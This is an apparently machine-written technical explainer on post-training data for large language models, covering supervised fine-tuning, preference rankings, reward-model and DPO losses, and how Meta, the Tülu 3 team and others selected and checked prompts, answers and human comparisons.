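# Data quality and preference rankings in the post-training of large language models

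## What post-training data is, and the claim that its quality matters most

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After pretraining, the model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it aims to make the model helpful, safe and capable. Post-training data consists of prompts, example answers, and people's judgements about which responses to a prompt are better.

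Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. Meta (2024) reported pretraining its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens of text. To train its InstructGPT models, whose training steps many later assistants copied, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with rankings (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Later datasets are larger. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model family, on 939,344 prompts with example answers and 354,192 preference examples (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*).

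These sets are small, but they change a model a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has the same architecture and 175 billion parameters but had no such training. That result compares having the data with not having it, so it doesn't show how much the quality of the data matters, which is harder to determine.

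### One prompt, from example answer to ranking

Suppose the prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old, in three sentences, why the sea is salty.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an annotator (a person the developer pays to write or rank text) writes a good answer to a prompt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of that answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes leaving the prompt tokens out of the loss, the number that training reduces, so that only the answer's tokens count toward it. Models can also write the answers, and they wrote many of those used for Llama 3.

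An example answer carries no information about the other answers the model might write, some nearly as good and some fluent but wrong. Rankings provide that information, and they are easier for annotators to produce. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert argues that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

The developer runs the SFT model twice on the salt prompt and gets two different responses because sampling is partly random. Suppose response A correctly explains, in three sentences, that rivers carry dissolved salt from rocks into the sea and that the salt stays behind when water evaporates. Response B is five sentences long and attributes the salt to fish. The annotator marks A as better. The prompt, the chosen response A and the rejected response B together form a preference pair.

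Developers collect preference rankings in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The Llama team had annotators compare two responses, each from a different model, partly for variety. Its annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response, on a four-level scale, and sometimes edited it to produce a third, better response.

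### The reward model and its loss

A reward model turns a large number of such pairs into a way of scoring any response. Developers usually build it from a language model, fitted with an output layer that gives a single number instead of a next token. For one pair, its loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{chosen}}$ and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and the logarithm is natural. The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which treats $\sigma$ of the score gap as the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the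 average loss over all pairs.

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the implied probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(2 - 1)$, or 73%, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Implied chance that the chosen response is preferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
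| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for that prompt changes nothing. Scores for different prompts may therefore not be comparable. After training, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the annotators' own example answers averaged zero.

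The formula also treats a mistaken label the same as a carefully chosen one. Suppose the annotator had clicked on B by mistake, while the reward model already scored A three points higher. The loss would be 3.05 instead of 0.05, and training would push the reward model towards the error.

### Using the ranking: PPO and DPO

Reinforcement learning puts the reward model in the annotator's place. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the language model generates a fresh response to the salt prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes responses that score above expectation more probable and the others less so. PPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities. No person looks at these responses: Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for PPO, none with a human label. (Where a program can check the answer, with a unit test for instance, developers can use that check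 as a verifiable reward in place of the reward model.) The quantity that PPO raises is the average score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The prompt is $x$, the response is $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts and responses. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring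 answers.

Rafailov and colleagues then showed how to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the same objective, which has a known exact solution. The best possible model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share this term, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

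$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. The model being trained assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ to the whole chosen response, given the prompt, and the reference model assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$. The other symbols mean the same as before. This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but each score is replaced by a measure of how much more probable the response has become since training began.

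Before the first update the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The Llama team set $\beta$ to 0.1. At that value, a gap of 1 requires the two logarithms to differ by 10, which means that A's probability relative to B's has grown by a factor of about 22,000. The change per token is small because responses in Llama 3's preference data average 284 tokens. If half of the change raises A and half lowers B, the probability of each token shifts by less than 2% on average.

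Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The weight is 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.73 at a gap of −1. *LLM Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, points out that DPO treats a whole response uniformly. In the salt example, the claim about fish in response B is penalized no more than the harmless words around it.

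For data suppliers, PPO and DPO differ mainly in how annotators' rankings reach the model. With PPO, the rankings train a reward model, which can average out some individual mistakes and then score text that no annotator saw. DPO trains the model directly on the ranked pairs, and the model generates no new text during training.

### Rejection sampling and on-policy data

A reward model can also be used more simply, for rejection sampling. For each prompt, the Llama team typically drew between 10 and 30 responses from its latest model, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and added it to the SFT data. A Manning textbook chapter describes the method as among the most widely used and least documented in the field. The Llama team ran the whole cycle six times, collecting new rankings and SFT data in each round.

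On-policy data are responses from the model being trained, or from a very recent version of it. PPO generates them during training. DPO accepts pairs from any source, so a developer can reuse a public dataset, but the model may then train on distinctions between texts it would never have written. When the model that produced a dataset was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues reduced this mismatch by first training their reference model on the chosen responses. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) went further, using a reward model to help select new pairs that better match the model training aims to produce.

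The Llama team trained its reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but for DPO it used mainly the newest batches, because those came from the best recent models. Lambert and colleagues generated responses with their own SFT model and had them compared with responses from other models.

### Meta's statement of April 2024

On 18 April 2024 Meta described the post-training of Llama 3 as a combination of SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. It wrote that the quality of the SFT prompts and the preference rankings has an "outsized influence" on how the finished models perform. Meta attributed some of the biggest improvements to careful curation of this data and several rounds of quality assurance on the annotators' work.

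Meta's announcement also offers an explanation of why rankings helped with reasoning and coding. A model that struggles with a question will sometimes produce the right chain of reasoning, so it can produce the right answer but "does not know how to select it". Training on rankings teaches the model to select that answer.

The model already assigns some probability to the right answer, but most of its attempts miss it. If one response in ten to a question is correct, the chance of at least one correct response is 65% among 10 samples and 96% among 30, so rejection sampling usually has a correct response to keep. The exact solution behind DPO also reweights responses the model can already produce. If correct responses earn a reward only 0.5 higher than wrong ones, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of a correct response go from 1 to 9 against to about 16 to 1 in favour. Real training only approximates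 this. Multiplying the odds by the same factor does little for an answer that the model would produce once in a billion attempts, and if the labels are reversed, the reweighting makes correct answers very rare.

This mechanism could make good rankings matter a lot, so Meta's claim is plausible, but the announcement does not test it. It contains no ablation, which is a training run with one ingredient changed and everything else held fixed. An ablation here would have meant training the same base model twice with the same algorithm, once on the original rankings and once on the rankings after quality assurance, and publishing both results. Meta instead published human ratings on 1,800 prompts comparing Llama 3 with Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5, which differ from it in many ways besides their rankings. A comparison with Llama 2 would not isolate the effect of the rankings either,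 because for Llama 3 Meta also enlarged the pretraining set sevenfold, quadrupled the amount of code in it and changed the tokenizer.

It is also unclear what the influence is outsized relative to, which could be the small volume of the data, the choice of algorithm, or what Meta's engineers had expected. Meta listed four key ingredients of Llama 3 (architecture, pretraining data, the scaling up of pretraining, and instruction fine-tuning) but did not rank them, so the idea that post-training data matters most goes beyond what it wrote. Lambert and colleagues come closer by calling training data and recipes the most important pieces of post-training, though "recipes" also includes algorithms and settings. They add that these are the least transparent pieces. In November 2024, none of the top 50 models on the public ranking site ChatBotArena had openly available post-training data.

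Training algorithms also changed over the same period. By July 2024 the Llama team no longer included PPO in its description of its post-training method, and it reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Only controlled comparisons can establish how much of a model's improvement came from the data and how much from changes like this one.

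### What "quality" can mean

Testing the claim also requires defining quality. Meta applied the word to both prompts and rankings in a single sentence, and researchers use it for several properties that need not occur together.

For prompts, quality mostly means difficulty and variety. If the model handles a prompt perfectly every time, its two responses will be equally good and the annotator will have no reason to prefer either one. The Llama team made its prompts more complex as the model improved from round to round. The team estimated difficulty by having Llama 3 count the intentions in a prompt and rate whole dialogues on a three-point scale.

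The quality of the responses matters most directly in SFT, where the model learns to reproduce them. The Llama team treated an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model prompted to grade it gave it full marks. The two measures often disagreed, so response quality is hard to measure with one number.

Whether a preference label is correct does not depend on how good the responses are, so even two poor responses can be ranked correctly. Label noise usually means preference labels that differ from those a careful and informed judge would give. The quality assurance that Meta described was presumably aimed mainly at reducing this noise. The Llama team kept only pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded the closer calls.

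The last property is fit, or how closely the responses resemble what the model in training currently writes. Unlike the other properties, fit can decline while the data stay the same, because the model changes. A pair that suited the model in the first round may be of little use by the sixth.

Improving a dataset in one of these respects can make it worse in another. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models improved considerably when trained on responses from a larger, more capable model, and the merit of those responses outweighed any lack of fit. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had no such model to learn from. Training it on its own responses, which fitted it perfectly, did not help and sometimes did harm until the team began running the generated code and using the results to correct it. In the coding data, merit conflicted with difficulty. The team at first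 kept only responses with full marks for both correctness and style, and benchmark scores fell, mainly because this filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts. The scores recovered after the team revised responses to the hardest prompts until they passed the filter.

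## Choosing prompts and example answers

### From writing answers to ranking them

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) describe starting SFT with public instruction data. They found that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality, especially for training a model to hold a conversation, so they set aside millions of these examples and had annotators at outside vendors write new ones. Each annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. One published example asks for a poem to help the user remember the first ten chemical elements, with one line for each. The team stopped at 27,540 examples because tens of thousands had proved enough for a good result.

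Touvron and colleagues wrote that this exchange improved their results notably, but they gave no scores. Part of the gain may have come from a better match to the model's purpose, because the new examples were in the conversational style that Meta wanted from a chat model and much of the old data was not. They also observed, without giving figures, that examples from different vendors and annotation platforms led to models with markedly different performance, which bears more directly on quality.

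The team then compared the annotators' answers with the SFT model's on 180 examples by hand, and was surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. "Often" is vague, and a sample of 180 could have estimated the rate only to within about 7 percentage points. Still, the team took the result as a reason to move annotators from writing answers to ranking them.

The likely reason for that move is that SFT makes the annotator's answer more probable even when the model would have written a better one. Once the model writes about as well as the annotators, roughly half of all new human answers will be worse than the model's own, so training on them hurts the model about as often as it helps. Ranking doesn't have this limit, because annotators can recognize good answers that they could not have written. Meta went on to collect over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, about 50 for every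 written example.

Those comparisons were also used to train a reward model, which made it possible to select example answers by rejection sampling. Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and median reward scores among up to 100 responses per prompt. As they drew more responses, the highest score rose while the median stayed about the same, and they interpreted the gap as the possible gain from rejection sampling.

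Using a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt does not ensure that the whole collection of answers is varied. Up to the third version of the chat model, the team trained each version only on the best responses from the version before. The third version was better overall but worse at some things, such as composing rhyming lines. The team reported that adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data solved the problem.

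### How the Llama team selected its data

By the time of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, people still supplied many of the prompts, but models wrote most of the answers. Finding enough good prompts was difficult. Valid mathematical questions become scarcer as their complexity increases, so the Llama team converted mathematical text from the pretraining data into questions and answers. It also classified mathematical skills and asked annotators for prompts on those where the model was weak. For programming, it showed the model random code snippets and asked it to write problems inspired by them, so that the set would cover rare topics as well as common ones.

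The team began selection with rejection sampling from 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually generated by the best model from the previous round or the model that was best at the skill in question. For languages other than English, the team checked that responses matched the language and script of the prompt before applying the reward model, so that a user who types Hindi in Latin letters does not get an answer in Devanagari.

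The team then cleaned the data with simple rules. Early data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. The team identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced how often they occurred, since a model sometimes needs to apologize.

The team then used a version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned as a classifier, to label every example with a broad topic ("mathematical reasoning") and a narrow one ("geometry and trigonometry"). These labels let the team see what its data consisted of and adjust the proportions in each round. In the final SFT data, 53% of examples were general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, 15% code, 8% exam-like questions, 3% multilingual and 0.1% long-context. The team repeated some high-quality sources several times during training and used only part of others.

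The Llama team scored quality with the reward model and the prompted Llama model described earlier. The prompted model rated general English answers on accuracy, instruction following and tone. It checked code answers for bugs and for whether they served the user's intention. Because the two scores often disagreed, the team kept examples that passed either test instead of requiring them to pass both. This option had the best recall on the team's internal test set, meaning that it missed the fewest good examples, but a bad example needs to pass only one test to be kept.

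Part of the disagreement may come from the reward model, whose scores for different prompts may not be comparable. A filter that keeps the top quarter of all examples compares scores across prompts, so it may favour prompts that tend to get high scores over examples that are unusually good.

After scoring difficulty, the team removed near-duplicates. It used a language model to turn each dialogue into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar dialogues into clusters. Within each cluster, it sorted the dialogues by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. It then went down the list, keeping only dialogues that were not too similar to any already kept.

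Suppose one cluster holds three dialogues about seawater. The first scores 9 (3 for quality times 3 for difficulty), the second 6 (3 × 2), and the third 2 (2 × 1). The team would keep the first, discard the second if it nearly paraphrases the first, and keep the third if it asks about something else. Among near-duplicates, the team would choose a harder dialogue of middling quality (2 × 2) over an easy one of top quality (3 × 1). A dialogue that resembles no other passes this step whatever its score, so the method preserves variety that a plain quality threshold could remove.

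### How a strict filter removed the hard prompts

Code seems to be the easiest kind of answer to check, because a computer can run it. The team ran the code in about a million synthetic programming dialogues. It also passed each solution through a parser and a style checker, had the model write unit tests, and sent failures back for correction. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but were fixed this way.

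Answers to real users' prompts are harder to check this way. Some users ask for pseudo-code or a change to a few lines of a long program, and neither runs on its own. The team used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge these answers. This was the strict filter described above, which lowered benchmark scores by removing hard prompts.

Filtering answers for quality can improve the average answer but leave the model training on a much easier set of tasks, even when every remaining example is good. Suppose 30% of prompts are hard, and answers pass the filter 90% of the time on easy prompts but only 20% of the time on hard ones. After filtering, hard prompts make up about 9% of the data.

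The team revised the failing answers until they passed, which kept the hard prompts in the data without lowering the standard for them. Revision takes more work than filtering because a person or model has to produce a better answer instead of just rejecting a bad one. The revised answers are also checked by the same judge, so any errors it tends to miss in difficult code remain in the data.

### More prompts or more pairs

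Lambert and colleagues tested whether money is better spent on new prompts or on more comparisons for existing prompts. For Tülu 3, they first added new prompts to the preference data, and the models they trained on it with DPO improved on several benchmarks. They then kept the prompts fixed and added pairs. The public dataset UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, which can form six different pairs. By using more of these combinations, the team built sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from the same 64,000 prompts.

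On average, the model trained on the largest set performed about as well as the one trained on the smallest. As the number of pairs grew, scores fell slightly on DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school math word problems) and AlpacaEval (open-ended chat).

The likely reason is that the extra pairs contain no new text. If a judge has rated four responses, those ratings determine all six comparisons, so the larger dataset mostly repeats what the smaller one contains. By the same logic, the 36 pairs in one of OpenAI's rankings of nine responses should be much less useful than 36 pairs from separate prompts. The experiment didn't test whether new responses to the existing prompts would help.

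It is less clear whether the prompts in the preference data should also be new to the model. The team compared 100,000 prompts that it had already used in SFT with prompts from the same sources that it had held back, and the unused prompts gave slightly better results. But with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, adding only those already used in SFT worked better than adding used and unused ones together. The best overall mixture contained both used and unused prompts, and none of these differences was large.

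The Llama 2 and Tülu 3 results on how much SFT data is enough seem to conflict because the two teams were measuring different things. Touvron and colleagues wanted Llama 2 to answer well in conversation, which a fairly small set can teach, and they considered tens of thousands of examples enough. Lambert and colleagues averaged Tülu 3's scores on twelve benchmarks, many of which test separate skills such as mathematics, programming and obeying exact instructions. They trained on samples of different sizes from their 939,344 examples and found that the average score kept rising up to the full set, with large gains on GSM8K, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell as the data grew.

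They also removed one kind of data at a time, retrained the 8-billion-parameter model and measured what it lost:

| Removed from the SFT data | Average score (full set: 60.1) | Largest loss on a single benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat conversations | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2: 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona prompts | 58.6 | IFEval: 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | GSM8K: 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety | 58.0 | Safety tests: 93.1 to 74.7 |

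IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The persona prompts are synthetic. The team asked a model to write each one from the point of view of one of about 250,000 imagined people, such as a machine learning researcher, so that it wouldn't keep inventing similar tasks.

Most of these effects were concentrated in particular benchmarks, which is hard to see from the averages. Without the persona prompts, the model lost 19.2 points on IFEval. That drop alone would lower the twelve-benchmark average by 1.6 points, slightly more than the average actually fell, so the other scores barely changed on balance. Only removing the WildChat conversations affected scores more widely. For most datasets, then, value depends on the skill being measured. It also depends on the stage of training. Preference pairs built from persona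 prompts for mathematics and code did not improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average.

Prompts that contain benchmark questions can make training data look better than it is, because a higher score may reflect memory instead of skill. Lambert and colleagues searched for test questions that shared strings of eight tokens with training prompts, and counted a question as overlapping if such matches covered more than half of it. They removed 11.3% of the examples from one mathematics dataset, NuminaMath-TIR. Scores dropped a little after these removals, as expected if the overlap had inflated them.

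### Rebuilding open datasets by quality score

Much of this selection involved trial and error. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tried a more systematic approach on Tülu 3's open SFT dataset and on SmolTalk, an open set of about 1.1 million examples designed for small models. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label each example's task type, prompt quality and response quality. In single exchanges, the prompt and response scores tended to rise together, since a vague question rarely gets a good answer. The link was weaker in longer conversations, because later turns often cleared up a poor opening question.

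Their first recipe used quality alone. It kept only prompts rated "excellent", and from those only responses with full marks in conversations or above-median scores in single exchanges. Applied to samples of about 100,000 examples from each dataset, it left about 80,000. The second recipe added about 3,000 examples from types of task that had become rare, and accepted slightly lower quality to get them. The team then applied this second recipe to the full datasets and called the result TuluTalk. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were:

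| SFT data | Examples | IFEval | Average of 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 sample | 100,000 | 66.03 | 48.07 |
| SmolTalk sample | 100,000 | 65.66 | 48.88 |
| Quality only | 80,000 | 64.38 | 48.33 |
| Quality and task type | 83,000 | 63.94 | 48.55 |
| Tülu 3, full | 939,000 | 74.09 | 50.32 |
| SmolTalk, full | 1,100,000 | 74.51 | 51.38 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 74.84 | 51.62 |

Selecting by quality alone lowered the IFEval score, as it had lowered Llama 3's coding scores. Djuhera and colleagues attributed the drop to the mixture of tasks. Requests for information, many of which contain detailed instructions, made up 25% of Tülu 3's data and 20% of SmolTalk, but only 12% of the filtered set. After their repair, Llama's mathematics and coding scores rose, but its IFEval score fell further, so the result did not confirm their explanation. The repair worked better for SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter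 model, whose IFEval score rose from 49.19 to 52.50.

They concluded that the gains come more from high-quality samples than from quantity, but quantity mattered more in their results than this suggests. Applying the same recipe to ten times as much data raised the average by 3.1 points and IFEval by 10.9. TuluTalk beat the unfiltered SmolTalk set by 0.24 points, and at the smaller scale a plain sample of SmolTalk beat both filtered mixtures. For comparison, when Lambert and colleagues retrained their 8-billion-parameter model with only the random seed changed, the average moved by 0.3 points. The published table also has identical scores for two unrelated benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, which looks like a copying error. Averages recomputed from the table's rows differ somewhat from the published ones but give the same order. The safest conclusion is that filtering made the dataset 14% smaller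 than Tülu 3 and 27% smaller than SmolTalk with no visible loss in performance.

The evidence for preference data is stronger. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) selected pairs from five open preference datasets and compared their selections with the best of the five, Tülu 3's preference data. They first kept pairs with good prompts, dropped the very easy ones, and required that a separate reward model score the chosen response reasonably high and above the rejected one. They then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and finally 3,000 pairs of reasoning questions and requests for information, for which "average" prompt quality was enough. The final set, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's.

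| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Qwen 2.5 7B: IFEval | Qwen 2.5 7B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (about 271,000 pairs) | 80.35 | 53.96 | 78.04 | 59.56 |
| Quality and reward only (170,000) | 79.38 | 54.16 | 77.28 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and code (187,000) | 80.19 | 55.36 | 78.67 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix (190,000) | 81.13 | 56.04 | 79.88 | 62.05 |

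Selecting by quality and reward alone again worsened instruction following, and on Llama it also worsened coding and advanced mathematics. This time the additions more than made up for the loss. UltraMix beat Tülu 3's data on average for all eight models that Djuhera and colleagues tested, by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. Some of that margin may come from UltraMix drawing on five sources instead of one.

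It is unclear why the last 3,000 pairs helped so much. They make up 1.6% of UltraMix, yet nearly every benchmark improved after they were added. Djuhera and colleagues attribute this to instruction-following examples, and they report that the share of requests for information rose from 33.4% to 38.7% in this step. But 3,000 new pairs could have raised that share by little more than one percentage point, so either the reported shares are wrong or the last step changed more than its description suggests. This discrepancy doesn't affect the overall comparison with Tülu 3's data.

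### Matching difficulty to the model

In both projects, the researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B label the difficulty of every prompt. They ignored the labels for the SFT data, because the labels had almost no correlation with the quality scores, and used them for the preference data only to drop the easiest prompts. Their limited use of the labels is surprising, since losing the hard coding prompts had clearly hurt Llama 3.

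One explanation is that a fixed label records how hard a prompt looks to another model, while training depends on how hard it is for the model in training. *HTPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, measures the second kind of difficulty. The model attempts a prompt $q$ several times, a program checks each answer, and the difficulty is the failure rate:

$$\text{diff}(q) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of correct responses}}{G}$$

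Here $G$ is the number of attempts. If six of eight answers are correct, the difficulty is 0.25, and it falls as the model improves. This measure needs many generated answers and a reliable way to check them. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats quality, difficulty and diversity as the three primary dimensions of training data. It lists less demanding ways to estimate difficulty: the model's loss on an example, its perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model), ratings from another model, or the example's length.

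The failure rate is useful because rankings and reinforcement learning both depend on differences between responses to the same prompt. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, two independent answers differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$. The last column of the table below gives the chance that eight answers are all right or all wrong. In that case, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of its group learns nothing from the prompt.

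| Chance of a correct answer | Two answers differ in correctness | Eight answers all right or all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% |
| 30% | 42% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 18% | 43% |
| 99% | 2% | 92% |

By this measure, the best prompts are those that the model gets right about half the time, and very easy and very hard prompts are equally useless. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small model to predict the success rate $\hat\gamma$ for each prompt, which avoids generating answers to prompts that training will not use. Each prompt then receives the score $-(\hat\gamma - 0.5)^2$. A predicted rate of 50% gives the highest score, 0, while 10% and 90% both give −0.16. As the model being trained improves, prompts that used to be too hard move towards 50%, so the training set becomes harder without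 a planned schedule.

When prompts are scored one at a time, the best-scoring ones may all resemble one another. The method therefore adds a term for diversity and builds each training batch step by step, balancing a prompt's difficulty against its similarity to the rest of the batch. The Llama team dealt with the same problem by removing near-duplicates.

The value of hard prompts also depends on model size. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Training on only the easier part of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so the hard examples added computing time without improving results.

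That finding is compatible with Llama 3's need for difficult coding prompts. The Llama models were much larger, and the team was doing SFT, where a model can learn from a question it always gets wrong because the training data includes a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a correct answer itself at least sometimes, and a small model may never do so on a very hard problem. A developer who discards prompts because the model always fails on them may therefore be losing prompts that would be useful for SFT.

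Most of the selection rules so far came from people who looked at a model's results, guessed what was missing and changed the data. In *CURATEEVO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this process for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They wrote the selection rules as a program and had a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 revise it over three rounds. In each round, they started from the same base model, Qwen3-4B, trained it on the selected data and tested it on held-out tasks. The coding agent studied the failures and changed the program to add, remove or repair examples. It then cut redundant examples to reduce the cost of training. If a revision did not improve the balance between performance and cost, the researchers restored the previous version.

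Wang and colleagues report average scores 3.2 points above earlier selection methods when they started from human-annotated records of agents at work, and 2.7 points above when they started from logs of real use. These gains can't be attributed to better training data alone, because the program also fills a memory that the finished agent uses while it works.

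## How human preference rankings are collected and checked

Meta and Nvidia have described different ways of collecting human preference rankings. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 and kept replacing the models whose responses its annotators compared. Nvidia built much smaller datasets and, from 2024, had at least three people judge each item.

### One comparison at Meta

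Annotators working on Llama 2 wrote a prompt, such as the question about the salty sea, and saw two responses, each from a different variant of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to make the responses more diverse. Annotators had to pick one response, with no option for a tie, and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure".

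Touvron and colleagues chose two-way comparisons mainly to collect as many different prompts as possible. The annotators also wrote the prompts, so each comparison could use a new one. Ranking several responses to each prompt would have produced more pairs but, judging by the later Tülu 3 experiments, little extra benefit.

When two responses are equally good, an annotator who is forced to choose picks almost at random. The lowest strength rating marks these cases, so the developer can leave them out or give them less weight.

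For Llama 3, annotators held whole conversations with the models and compared responses at every turn. The team then split each conversation into separate examples, one per turn, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The lowest rating became "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure.

The annotator could then improve the winner, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change. In the salt example, response A might be correct but use the word "evaporates", which some ten-year-olds don't know. The annotator replaces it with a simpler phrase, and the edited version ranks above A, which ranks above B.

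Editing response A turns one comparison into three, because the edited response is preferred to both A and B. The comparison between the edited response and A is unusually informative because the two differ only in what the annotator thought needed fixing. A and B differ in length, accuracy and wording, and the label doesn't record which of these differences determined the annotator's choice.

### Separate rules for safety

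Helpfulness and safety can conflict. Clear instructions for making a bomb, for example, help the person who asked for them but violate Meta's safety guidelines. Touvron and colleagues therefore collected separate annotations for helpfulness and safety, each with its own guidelines.

In the safety task, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad response and then chose the safer response. The guidelines listed the risks to cover: crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. They also listed ways of disguising a request, including role play, false premises and misspelling. Under the guidelines, a good response deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks, and then adds further information if possible. The team revised the guidelines as it identified new risks.

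Each safety comparison also received a label for whether the responses were safe. In 18% of comparisons only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. The team left out comparisons in which an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would generally prefer the safer one.

The label is needed because "chosen" means only "better than the other response", and in more than a third of these comparisons the chosen response was unsafe. Training on such a pair with DPO would make an unsafe response more probable, and a reward model trained on it would learn only that one unsafe response is less bad than another.

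Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the annotators' choice 63% of the time and the safety model 56%, where guessing would give 50%. On safety comparisons, the helpfulness model scored 63% and the safety model 65%. The models evidently learned different standards from the two kinds of annotation, although their training prompts also differed.

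For Llama 3, Meta added borderline prompts, which resemble dangerous requests but deserve a helpful answer, such as how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Meta found that safety data from its vendors was prone to errors and inconsistencies, especially where the policy was subtle, and built AI-assisted tools to help its reviewers check the data. It also reported that extensive ablations showed quality mattered more than quantity for safety data, but it gave no figures.

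### Fresh comparisons for each new model

A reward model learns to recognize the kinds of mistakes made by the models that wrote its training responses. In early rounds, its training data might include many pairs like the salt example, where one response is right and the other says the salt comes from fish. After some training, the language model stops making that mistake, and its responses differ in subtler ways, such as whether they explain where the rivers get their salt. The reward model has been trained on few comparisons of that kind, so its scores for them are less reliable, but training still pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses.

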